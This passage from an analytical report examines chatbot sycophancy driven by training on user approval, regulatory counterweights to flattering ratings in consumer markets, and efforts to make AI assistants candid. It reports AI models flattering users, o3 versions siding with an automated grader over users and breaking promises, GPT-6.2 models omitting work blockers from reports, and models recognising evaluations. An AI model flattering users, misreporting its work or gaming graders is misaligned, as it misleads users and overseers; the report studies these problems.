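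Publicity probably also changed how users saw the praise. A tester who read that their business plan was brilliant couldn't easily tell whether ChatGPT praised every plan. After the launch, people deliberately tried absurd ideas and posted the answers. Anyone who saw ChatGPT praise the cereal cafe could work out that their own compliment meant little. The screenshots gave everyone who saw them a comparison that separate users in a small test could not give each other.

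HH may also have won for reasons other than flattery. OpenAI had tried to improve its memory and problem-solving, and the company's *Model Release Notes* described it as more proactive in guiding conversations. A chatbot that remembers more and keeps suggesting next steps could bring people back without praising them. This would help reconcile HH's success with the experiment in which extra flattery alone made an ordinary chatbot slightly less popular.

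### Training on user signals

OpenAI was selecting models for user approval before April 2025. In its August 2024 release notes, the company announced a GPT-4o update that users tended to prefer, and admitted that it could not say exactly how the answers differed. A company that picks a model without knowing why users prefer it can easily pick a more flattering one.

Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal story *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that OpenAI relied more deeply on users' choices. ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day and asked which they preferred. People involved in training said that OpenAI used these choices to train GPT-4o, an approach it called "local user preference optimization," or LUPO. This is compatible with OpenAI's statement that it added the thumbs-up reward in April 2025,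 because choosing between two answers is a different signal from a thumbs-up.

Early versions trained heavily on these signals did not improve much on OpenAI's internal tests of subjects such as science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, the public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. Someone who had worked on GPT-4o described the resulting rise in ChatGPT's daily users as a "'wow' bump" rather than a small one.

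That remark is the most direct evidence that training on approval increased use, but it comes from one unnamed person and includes no figures. GPT-4o could also handle speech and images, which may have attracted people regardless of its tone. Unnamed staff told the Wall Street Journal that some colleagues had warned that overusing approval signals could make the model unsafe. Engineers kept relying on the signals because the results with users were so good.

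Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the New York Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Her concern dated from 2020, when OpenAI supplied the technology for Replika, an app whose users created AI friends and often fell in love with them.

### The objections to GPT-5

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which the company described as "less effusively agreeable." Stanford University psychiatrists working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media later compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Many users hated the change. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt...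 human."

Within days Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Customers may have been rejecting candor, but they also had other grievances. OpenAI had removed the old models without notice, which disrupted people's work, and some users suspected that it was sending their questions to cheaper models. People also missed a familiar personality. Someone who misses a chatbot's warmth may not miss its false praise, though the two are hard to separate. Altman said that he had underestimated how much people depended on the old models and called their sudden removal a mistake.

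OpenAI soon announced that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" because users had found it too formal. Its statement, reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, said the additions would be "small, genuine touches like 'Good question'," and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish those tests with the statement. They would be worth seeing because warmer training made models less accurate in the experiments. Some customers disliked the new tone. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that "Great question!" had started appearing in answers.

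By October Altman was saying that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again. Users could choose among personalities that included "friendly" and "candid." That month Turley sent all employees an internal alert called a "Code Orange." Four employees with access to the company's Slack told the New York Times that he wrote that OpenAI was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

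In December Altman declared a "code red" after Google released a strong new model. According to the Wall Street Journal, his memo called for "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena. The company said that it had adjusted its training to keep feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced users' ratings against expert review and safety systems. The memo shows that OpenAI still considered user approval a good way to improve ChatGPT eight months after it had caused so much trouble, but not that the company wanted the flattery back.

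Only some of the updates that followed made ChatGPT more pleasing. OpenAI's release notes describe a more conversational default personality in January 2026, then a "more measured and grounded" tone in February. In March the company reduced caveats that interrupted conversations, but also cut back on teasers such as "You'll never believe...", which could have kept people clicking. In May it made everyday conversation more natural and reduced overly long answers. Users complain about preachiness, hype and padding as well as bluntness, so responding to their complaints does not always lead to more flattery.

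### The retirement of GPT-4o

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that feedback from people who liked its warmth had shaped the two models after GPT-5. Those models let users adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, calculated that 0.1% of ChatGPT's daily users could mean about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put the daily audience in the hundreds of millions, so 0.1% would be several hundred thousand people. Some of these users flooded a podcast's live chat when Altman was a guest. Others tried to rebuild the chatbot on their own computers, using the GPT-4o access that OpenAI still sold to developers.

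The 0.1% may understate how many people want a flattering assistant. Only paying subscribers could open the menu for selecting a model, as Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) noted, so free users could not choose GPT-4o. If 5% of daily users paid, 0.1% of all daily users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Most people also stay with whatever model a product gives them. The default had become warmer by then, so many people who had missed GPT-4o's manner may have found enough of it in the newer models.

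The figure suggests that the protest came from a small group with strong feelings. OpenAI gave in to that group in August and overruled it six months later. The company had an interest in making the group look small, although nothing contradicts its figure.

### Evidence from Grok and Claude

Like OpenAI, Elon Musk's AI company xAI released a popular update that was more sycophantic. It released Grok 4.1 in November 2025 after two weeks of trials on live users. People in blind comparisons preferred it to the previous model 64.78% of the time, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025). It ranked first on LM Arena, where Grok 4 had ranked 33rd.

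xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), a safety document published on the same day, reports how often the models gave in when a user asked a factual question and suggested a wrong answer. Grok 4 did so 7% of the time. The two versions of Grok 4.1 did so 19% and 23% of the time, about three times as often. xAI wrote that it had trained the model to be less sycophantic and that this had worked. Both statements can be true if Grok 4.1 would have been even worse without that training.

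The numbers are somewhat credible because they come from xAI and reflect badly on it. But they don't show that users preferred Grok 4.1 because it gave in more often. xAI had also worked on the model's style, creativity and factual accuracy, and few users would have noticed the difference measured by the sycophancy test in ordinary conversation.

xAI did much of this tuning with other AI models as judges, so the approval that shaped Grok 4.1 came partly from software. In work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found that as reinforcement learning continued, versions of o3 without safety training increasingly sided with what they had learned their automated grader rewarded over what users or developers wanted. A late version broke an explicit promise in 87% of trials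 after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task and in 9% after learning that it rewarded honesty, compared with 40% and 24% for an earlier version.

The most detailed figures on sycophancy in everyday use come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which sampled a million conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, from March and April 2026. After removing repeat users, Anthropic found about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A version of Claude graded whether the assistant had been willing to push back, hold its position and keep its praise in proportion.

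It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations. The rate was 25% when people asked about relationships and 38% when they asked about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. The theory would predict this pattern if softening grows where users cannot check the answer. No event will show whether an assistant was right about someone's spiritual path, and a user's account of a quarrel gives only one side.

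Claude was also sycophantic more often when users pushed back: in 18% of the conversations where people disputed what it had told them, compared with 9% of those where they didn't. Some users were in effect teaching the assistant, within a single conversation, which answer they would accept. People pushed back more often about relationships (21%) than about other subjects (15% on average).

Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship problems that imitated this pressure. Claude produced two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. To test the next model, Opus 4.7, researchers had it continue from the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Its rate of sycophancy on relationships was half that of the previous model, and it improved on other subjects too. Anthropic cautioned that it had changed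 many things between the two models and could not say how much the new training had contributed. The company also gave no figures on whether users liked the more candid model as much, which another company would most want to know before copying the training.

*Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 Anthropic study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the assistant could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, occurring in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations depending on the subject. But conversations with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up ratings than average, according to The Decoder, although the pattern reversed in some cases. A company that used those ratings as a training reward could teach its model to do more of what puts people at risk.

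### What retention data would settle

It is unclear whether flattery keeps users. The evidence that it does comes from the employees who described HH's daily return rate and the person who remembered the "wow" bump, but both comparisons involved models that differed in many ways. Total user numbers don't settle the question either. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays that ChatGPT missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was still struggling with cancellations. That happened after OpenAI had made the chatbot warmer, but rivals were also improving, and nobody knows how many subscribers a colder ChatGPT would have lost.

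A months-long test on ordinary users could settle the question if it compared two versions of the assistant that were equally capable and warm but differed in how readily they agreed with people. The company would have to count users who canceled or moved to a competitor, as well as daily visits. It would also need separate results for personal advice and for work that users can check, since an average could hide opposite effects.

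Such a test would have to be very large. Suppose a candid assistant keeps 90% of its users each month and a flattering one keeps 90.5%. After a year, the candid assistant has 28.2% of its original users and the flattering one has 30.2%, or 7% more customers. To have a good chance of detecting the difference in a single month, a company would need about 56,000 people in each group. ChatGPT has enough users for many such tests. The academic experiments had no more than a couple of thousand participants each, so they could easily have missed an effect that would matter a great deal to a business.

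A high rate of return is not evidence that users are doing well, so OpenAI would also have to ask how they are. Hannah Wong, OpenAI's spokesperson, told the New York Times that people's return "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to." But when OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that ChatGPT harmed them, because unhappy people may use it more.

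## Rules and designs that kept unwelcome facts in consumer markets

A company that judges its product by approval and return visits may lose customers by being candid. A counterweight is a law, payment rule, test or design that makes candor less damaging to the company or softening unwelcome facts more damaging. Regulators have tried counterweights on pollution audits, home appraisals, restaurant kitchens, batteries and loans. The evidence is best for pollution audits, because researchers tested that reform in a randomized experiment.

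### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In 1995, farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat sued the state government for letting industry dump waste in an irrigation canal. The High Court responded by making heavily polluting plants undergo regular audits by outside firms, as 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) recounts. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure the plant's pollution and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

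Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but complete measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's help. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random half stayed under the old rules for two years, while the others followed new ones:

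- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

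Late in the second year, the engineers also made unannounced visits to plants under the old rules. For airborne particles, these plants' auditors had reported that 93% met the legal limit, and had put 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, probably because making up a passing number was cheaper than taking a measurement.

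Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by 80%, to about 5% of readings. Some misreporting continued, since auditors still reported too many particle readings just below the limit.

Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm reported violations more often at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors. This is the best support so far for the prediction that raters are more lenient when the people they judge pay them.

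The support is not conclusive, because the auditors also faced backchecks and earned more, and the sample was too small to test each change separately. Reported pollution rose abruptly when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor under the new rules became eligible for it at once. Duflo and colleagues argued that the changes worked together. If nobody checked their work, auditors could collect the higher fees without doing better work, and if plants could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business.

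About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% reduction. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

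The board's penalties explain this pattern. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate audits gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the board was likely to act on them.

The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules raised the estimate, and capping the extreme readings lowers it to 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers had good reason to think those readings were real, because the same plants had polluted heavily before. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

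### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but it needed the High Court's permission and did not start until 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, and the fee is fixed in advance. But according to 3ie, the board had not introduced on-site backchecks by 2019, and its officials were reviewing the audit reports themselves. J-PAL's account of the expansion does not mention this.

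According to Lokmat Times, India's national auditor later complained that the audit reports were not public and lacked data on chimney emissions, which defeated the scheme's purpose. The experiment cannot show how much of the gain in honesty survived, because it tested random assignment and central payment only together with backchecks.

Evidence from Italy suggests that random assignment can help without the rest of the Gujarat package. Vannutelli studied a reform that assigned auditors to towns at random instead of letting local politicians appoint them. Towns covered by the reform improved their budget surpluses and repaid more debt. The test is indirect because Vannutelli measured the towns' finances rather than the accuracy of the audits.

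In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors but leave fees to later guidelines. Under the rules, an auditor's functions also include audits "upon assignment by the project proponent," meaning the company being audited. If companies can use that clause to choose their own auditors, the problem that the Gujarat experiment addressed could return.

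### Home appraisals

An American mortgage lender usually asks an appraiser to estimate a home's value before making a loan. If the estimate is lower than the agreed price, the buyer may be unable to borrow enough and the sale can fall through. The seller, the agents and the loan officer therefore want a high estimate, and the buyer often does too. Before 2009, an appraiser who disappointed them risked getting no more work from that lender.

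An investigation by Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, led to the Home Valuation Code of Conduct, which took effect on May 1, 2009. The mortgage buyers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac agreed to require lenders to follow it. The code barred lenders from pressing appraisers to reach a target value and barred loan officers from choosing appraisers. Bloomberg View's *Guess What's Holding Back Housing* (2015) explains that Congress replaced the code with the Dodd-Frank Act a year later but kept its rules.

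Enforcement of the code started slowly. Six weeks after it took effect, many appraisers still had nowhere to report violations, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Despite new rules, appraisers say pressure remains*.

Ding and Nakamura studied the code's results in *The Impact of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct*. They used both approved and unapproved mortgage applications, so their data could include purchases that a low appraisal prevented, which records of completed loans leave out. Inflated valuations became less likely after the code took effect, but valuations were still too high on average. Appraisals below the agreed price became significantly more common.

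Shi and Zhang (2015), in *Appraisal inflation*, studied refinancing, where an owner replaces one mortgage with another and there is no sale price to compare with the appraisal. They found that after May 2009, borrowers were less likely to default on loans covered by the code than on similar loans outside it. Inflated appraisals make default more likely by letting people borrow more than their homes justify. But lenders were tightening many standards after the financial crisis, perhaps more for one group of loans than for the other.

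The code probably made appraisals more honest, but the evidence is weaker than in Gujarat, and the reform was milder. The lender still hired the appraiser, though through different staff, and appraisers valuing a property for a purchase still normally saw the agreed price. No independent expert routinely repeated the valuation.

Even a second appraisal would have been a weaker check than a second pollution reading, because two honest appraisers can differ by thousands of dollars over the same house. A sale price shows only what one buyer agreed to pay. A low appraisal may therefore be candid or mistaken. Low appraisals became more common after 2009, possibly because appraisers felt freer to disappoint people, or because lenders had begun to hire appraisers who knew the neighborhood less well.

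### Grades in restaurant windows

In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection near the entrance, even if the grade was poor. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C.

In an influential 2003 evaluation, the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores had risen by about 5%. Customers had also begun to respond to hygiene. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue had not depended on its score, but afterward it was about 5% higher with an A. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by 20%. This was the most important result because higher scores could have come from more generous inspectors rather than cleaner kitchens, but generous scoring would not have reduced admissions.

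Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that this health gain disappeared when they used better data and methods. Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history in the years before the cards appeared. Suppose 100 people a year are normally hospitalized with food poisoning and an outbreak raises the number to 125. If the outbreak ends just as grading begins, admissions fall by 20% even if the grades have no effect.

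Illness also fell sharply in 1998 in other Southern California counties that had not changed their grading. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to those counties and found the same apparent benefit. They also warned that a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions, so a comparison over a few years can easily produce a false result. Methods that avoided this problem could not reliably detect even a large benefit.

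Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They still found a clear decline in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but no statistically significant decline relative to the rest of Southern California. A regional outbreak is the simpler explanation for this pattern, though it is possible, as they considered, that the cards also influenced neighboring areas. The grades may have prevented some illness, but the 20% figure is no longer good evidence that they did.

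Grades can also lose their meaning over time. If nearly every restaurant has an A, diners learn very little from the card. The Transparency Policy Project cites some evidence that inspectors in Los Angeles became more lenient. *Fudging the nudge*, an earlier article by Ho, documented "uniform grade inflation" in San Diego, which also used letter grades, and inconsistent scoring in New York.

Inspectors work for the government, so restaurants do not pay them for an A. But an inspector who gives 89 points instead of 90 has to face an owner who will lose the top grade over one point. The clients who rounded up freelancers' ratings were in a similar position, and the auditors in Gujarat also favored numbers that narrowly passed. Showing customers the exact score would make a single point matter less, although they might find it harder to interpret.

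Making display compulsory does solve one problem, which is that restaurants can opt out of voluntary grades. Maricopa County in Arizona introduced voluntary grades in October 2011, and inspectors began asking managers at the start of each surprise inspection whether they wanted one. Many restaurants declined, and those that accepted were not consistently cleaner than those that didn't. The theory of unraveling predicts instead that clean restaurants will accept and that diners will assume the worst about the rest.

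Where a score appears also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project in which the review site Yelp posted San Francisco's hygiene scores on restaurants' pages.

*Digitizing Disclosure* reports that after Yelp began showing restaurants' inspection scores, interest in buying from low-scoring restaurants, measured by users' behavior on the site, fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. Yelp then added a warning for only the worst scores, and interest fell by a further 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to get another. The inspection results were already available, so the gain came from showing them where people were choosing a restaurant.

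### Battery health as a standard number

A law can define a battery's condition as a percentage and specify how to measure it, so the result depends less on an inspector's judgment, which can drift. Apple added such a percentage to iPhones in 2018, after public anger over slowed phones. European and Californian rules now aim to make battery health visible without relying on public pressure.

Since June 20, 2025, an EU regulation has required new smartphones and tablets to show their owners when the battery was made, when it was first used, how many full charging cycles it has been through, and how much charge it can hold as a percentage of its rated capacity. This must appear in the settings or somewhere else the owner can reach. The regulation fixes the rated capacity as the reference, so a maker cannot make an old battery look better by comparing it with a lower starting point. The display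 requirement itself sets no numerical margin of error.

The EU's Euro 7 rules for cars go further. They took effect for newly approved types of car on November 29, 2026, and will cover all new cars a year later. Their central measure, the state of certified energy, compares the energy a battery can deliver now with what it could deliver when regulators approved the model. If a battery could deliver 60 kilowatt-hours when new and can now deliver 54, its state of certified energy is 90%.

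Nordisk Bil's *The used EV's biggest blind spot is about to get fixed* explains that used-car buyers will be able to read this figure from the car instead of relying on the seller's word. The rule covers plug-in hybrids and fully electric cars, but not vehicles already on the road. It also addresses third-party pressure, since the seller of a worn car would often prefer that the buyer not see the number.

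The display has to be accurate as well as visible. Under UN Global Technical Regulation No. 22, the model for these rules, authorities test a small sample of used cars and compare each display with a laboratory measurement. A group of cars passes if its displays overstate battery health by no more than 5 percentage points on average, with an allowance for sampling error. Because the test does not penalize understatement, it gives carmakers a reason to estimate cautiously, which counters the incentive to please customers with a high number.

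Under Euro 7, a car's battery must also keep at least 80% of its original energy for five years or 100,000 kilometers, and 72% for eight years or 160,000 kilometers, whichever limit comes first. This gives carmakers a second motive to overstate battery health, because an accurate display could reveal that a model has failed the standard. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1764* (2026) makes durability checks on used cars compulsory. It also lets a manufacturer declare a higher standard for its own batteries, which could help a company with durable batteries prove that they last.

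The same regulation requires a test of electric cars' range at low temperatures, a weak point in Tesla's South Korean advertising, but authorities do not have to repeat that test on used cars.

A California rule requires electric cars to show drivers the battery's state of health and charging rate. It applies to 40% of each manufacturer's 2026 models and to all models from 2027, according to InsideEVs. The state wanted used-car buyers to be able to judge the battery, which is expensive to repair, and so feel safer choosing an electric car. It expected this information to help electric car sales overall, even if it was sometimes unwelcome.

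Manufacturers objected that the rule's technical standard called for figures to the nearest tenth, which drivers might find hard to read. In its *ACC II ZEV Enforcement Discretion for 2026 and 2027 Model Years* (2025), the California Air Resources Board agreed to accept whole numbers, so a battery at 85.4% can show 85%. The rounded figure is slightly less precise but omits nothing that would matter to a buyer.

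The rule's legal status is less secure. In June 2025, Congress and President Trump revoked the federal permission California relies on to enforce the wider set of regulations that includes the display rule. California sued to restore the permission.

It is too early to know what effect these car rules will have. Researchers could compare the prices of worn and healthy used cars before and after buyers could see the difference, and regulators could publish how often displays fail the laboratory test. The phone rule has been in force longer, but many of the phones it covers still have fairly new batteries, so their owners have seen little bad news.

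Much will depend on how battery health is defined. A separate EU law on batteries also requires information about their condition, but the Battery Pass consortium, a publicly funded group working on electric car batteries, has criticized it for leaving unclear how to measure that condition. Different methods can give substantially different percentages for the same battery, so a company that can choose its method can report a higher one.

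### Telling borrowers why they were refused

An American lender that turns down a credit application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the main reasons or explain how to ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. If the lender relied on a credit report, it must name the bureau that supplied the report and explain the applicant's rights to get a free copy and dispute errors. Since 2011, lenders have also had to disclose any credit score they used and the main factors that lowered it.

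Applicants know when they have been refused credit, but someone who receives a loan at 9% interest may not know that other customers pay 6%. Since January 2011, another rule has therefore required a lender to notify a customer when it uses a credit report to offer them materially worse terms than a substantial share of its customers receive.

A lender can set a cutoff score that about 40% of its borrowers exceed and send this notice to everyone below it. Alternatively, it can give every applicant their credit score and explain how it compares with other people's. The second option spares the lender from telling particular customers that they got a worse deal. It is also a weaker warning to the people who most need one, because every applicant receives it.

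These notices can help people correct mistakes in their credit reports, which a refused applicant might otherwise never think to check. In a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study, about one in five consumers had an error that a credit bureau corrected after a dispute, and about one in 20 had errors serious enough that correcting them could have led to better loan terms.

There is little direct evidence on what refusal notices achieve. In the closest good experiment, Tatiana Homonoff, Rourke O'Brien and Abigail Sussman worked with a lender that emailed student loan borrowers to encourage them to look at their credit scores. Borrowers who received the emails were less likely to fall behind on payments, and a survey found them less likely to overestimate their scores. This suggests that people can use an unflattering score. But those borrowers chose whether to look, while applicants receive a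 refusal notice without asking for it, often too late to save the application.

Credit notices are easier to check than most other counterweights. The lender knows whether it refused the loan and which information it used, so a regulator can compare the notice with the lender's records without having to establish whether the applicant would have repaid.

### What each measure needs

All of these measures depend on some agreement about what the truth is. An engineer can take a second sample from a chimney, and a laboratory can measure the energy a battery delivers, but a second appraiser can only offer another opinion. This probably explains much of why the results were clearer in Gujarat than for home appraisals, although the Gujarat reform was also more thorough and better tested.

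An agreed measure works only if someone repeats the measurements, paid for by someone other than the party they might embarrass, and if false reports have consequences. Gujarat had legal limits and standard instruments before the experiment, but its auditors still invented numbers. Governments seem most inclined to drop the repeat measurements, as Gujarat did when it adopted random assignment and fixed fees but left out the backchecks.

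The table ranks the measures by the strength of the evidence that they made information more candid or helped it reach people. It includes settings that let users hide a score from themselves, such as the bathroom scale that can show a smiling face instead of a weight.

| Measure | Evidence | Agreed measure of the truth | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors, central payment and backchecks | Strong: a randomized experiment found 80% fewer false reports, but Gujarat later dropped the backchecks | Yes: repeatable pollution readings | Money for repeat visits and a regulator that acts on violations |
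| Hygiene scores and warnings on Yelp | Moderate: low-scoring restaurants attracted less interest | Partly: inspectors follow a checklist but use judgment | A website willing to show the scores where people choose |
| Separating appraisers from loan officers | Moderate: fewer inflated valuations, but still too high on average | Weak: honest appraisers disagree | Enforcement, and protection for appraisers who give low values |
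| Compulsory hygiene grades | Mixed: inspection scores and customers responded, but the health gain is disputed | Partly: grades can drift upward | Checks on inspectors' consistency |
| Notices to borrowers | Limited: related experiments are encouraging, but direct tests are scarce | Yes, for the lender's decision and the data it used | Specific reasons and a working way to dispute errors |
| Standard battery displays | Too early to know | Yes, where the law defines the measurement | Laboratory checks on used products |
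| Letting users hide their own scores | Untested | Not needed for hiding, but the stored score must still be accurate | A reader who bears the consequences and can change their mind |

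## Counterweights tried on AI assistants

Regulators can't cap flattery by AI assistants the way they can cap how far a battery display overstates the battery's health, because no instrument measures flattery. Most attempts to make assistants more candid have therefore come from the companies themselves, through new tests, training methods and settings.

### What OpenAI promised and what it published

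After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised in May 2025 to change how it approves models. It said it would:

- test for sycophancy before each launch;
- treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good;
- give more weight to the judgment of experts who had talked to the model;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

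The first promise is the easiest to check, and at first OpenAI kept it publicly. The GPT-5 system card, a safety document from August 2025, reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the standard model, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. OpenAI had also used such scores as a training reward. In early measurements of real conversations, it found 69% less sycophancy in those with free users and 75% less in those with paying users.

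Sycophancy is harder to track in later documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has headings for health, hallucinations and deceptive interactions with users, but none for sycophancy in its chapters on safety and alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published a month later, has similar headings on safety, health and hallucinations. OpenAI may still run the sycophancy test and report the results under another name, or not report them. A separate sycophancy score for every model would let outsiders see whether the improvement in GPT-5 lasted.

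Outsiders never see the decisions covered by the promises about blocking launches and trusting experts. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (July 2025), by four former technology officials from US federal agencies, pointed out that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them. OpenAI had also not disclosed what results a model needed before release. Even a company that kept its word would find this hard to prove, because the public would never see the models it blocked.

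The launch of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026 partly shows how OpenAI handles a known problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI released the models and added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced the omissions.

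OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls the problem "blocker deception," and deception was on the 2025 list of possible reasons to stop a launch. OpenAI had promised to consider such problems but had not promised to block every model that got worse on one test, so the release did not necessarily break its word. OpenAI also disclosed the weakness at launch, as promised. But it published no threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how bad the omissions would have had to be to stop the launch.

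Leaving out an obstacle is a form of softening, because it makes the work look better than it was. Suppose someone asks an assistant to check 12 invoices and it cannot open one of them. If it reports that the invoices add up, the user may pay a bill that nobody has checked. Most users would want to know about the unopened invoice, so the omission is probably not a response to their dislike of bad news. Training may have rewarded reports that looked complete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thought that Astra was very good at producing work that an automated grader would rate highly. This fits the training explanation but does not prove it.

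OpenAI's tests may also be getting less reliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being evaluated. A model that recognizes a sycophancy test might hold its position during the test but still give in to ordinary users.

### A reward for honest answers

Developers could train assistants to be more candid if they had a reward that favored honesty over agreement. When a question has a known answer, they can reward that answer. For other questions they need a different signal, and one candidate comes from research on surveys.

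*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) adapts the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule Dražen Prelec devised in 2004 to encourage honest survey answers. The rule gives a higher score to answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. It assumes that people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. For example, people who dislike a film expect dislike to be more common than its fans do. The fans therefore lower the group's prediction of dislike, so sincere dislike tends to be more common than predicted, and the same is true of sincere liking.

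Mytsyk and colleagues treated repeated answers from one model as the survey's respondents. The model received a true/false question along with a user's opinion about it, and answered 64 times. Each time it also predicted what percentage of people would say "true." The main part of the score for answer $k$ was

$$\ln\left(\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}\right)$$

where $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of the 64 responses that gave that answer and $\bar{y}_k$ is the share they predicted on average (using a geometric mean). A second part rewarded each response for predicting the actual split accurately. Training then made the higher-scoring responses more likely.

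Suppose the user insists that a statement is false, and the model says "true" in 40 of 64 responses and "false" in the other 24. If every response predicted an even split, "true" was more common than predicted and scores $\ln(0.625/0.5)$, or about 0.22. "False" scores about −0.29, so training moves the model away from the user's opinion without anyone supplying the right answer.

The method can also backfire if the predictions are inaccurate. If every response had predicted that 75% would say "true," then "true" would score −0.18 and "false" would score 0.41, and training would reward agreement with the user. The predictions therefore have to become accurate before the method can reduce sycophancy. In four of the five training runs that used the truth serum's scores on one model, sycophancy rose for a while before it fell, as the theory predicts. Each version was run only once, so this could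 be chance.

The theory depends on three assumptions:

- The 64 responses behave like separate people who each have a private opinion and try to maximize their score.
- Each opinion carries information about the others, so the model must be genuinely unsure.
- A sycophantic response ignores its own opinion and repeats the user's.

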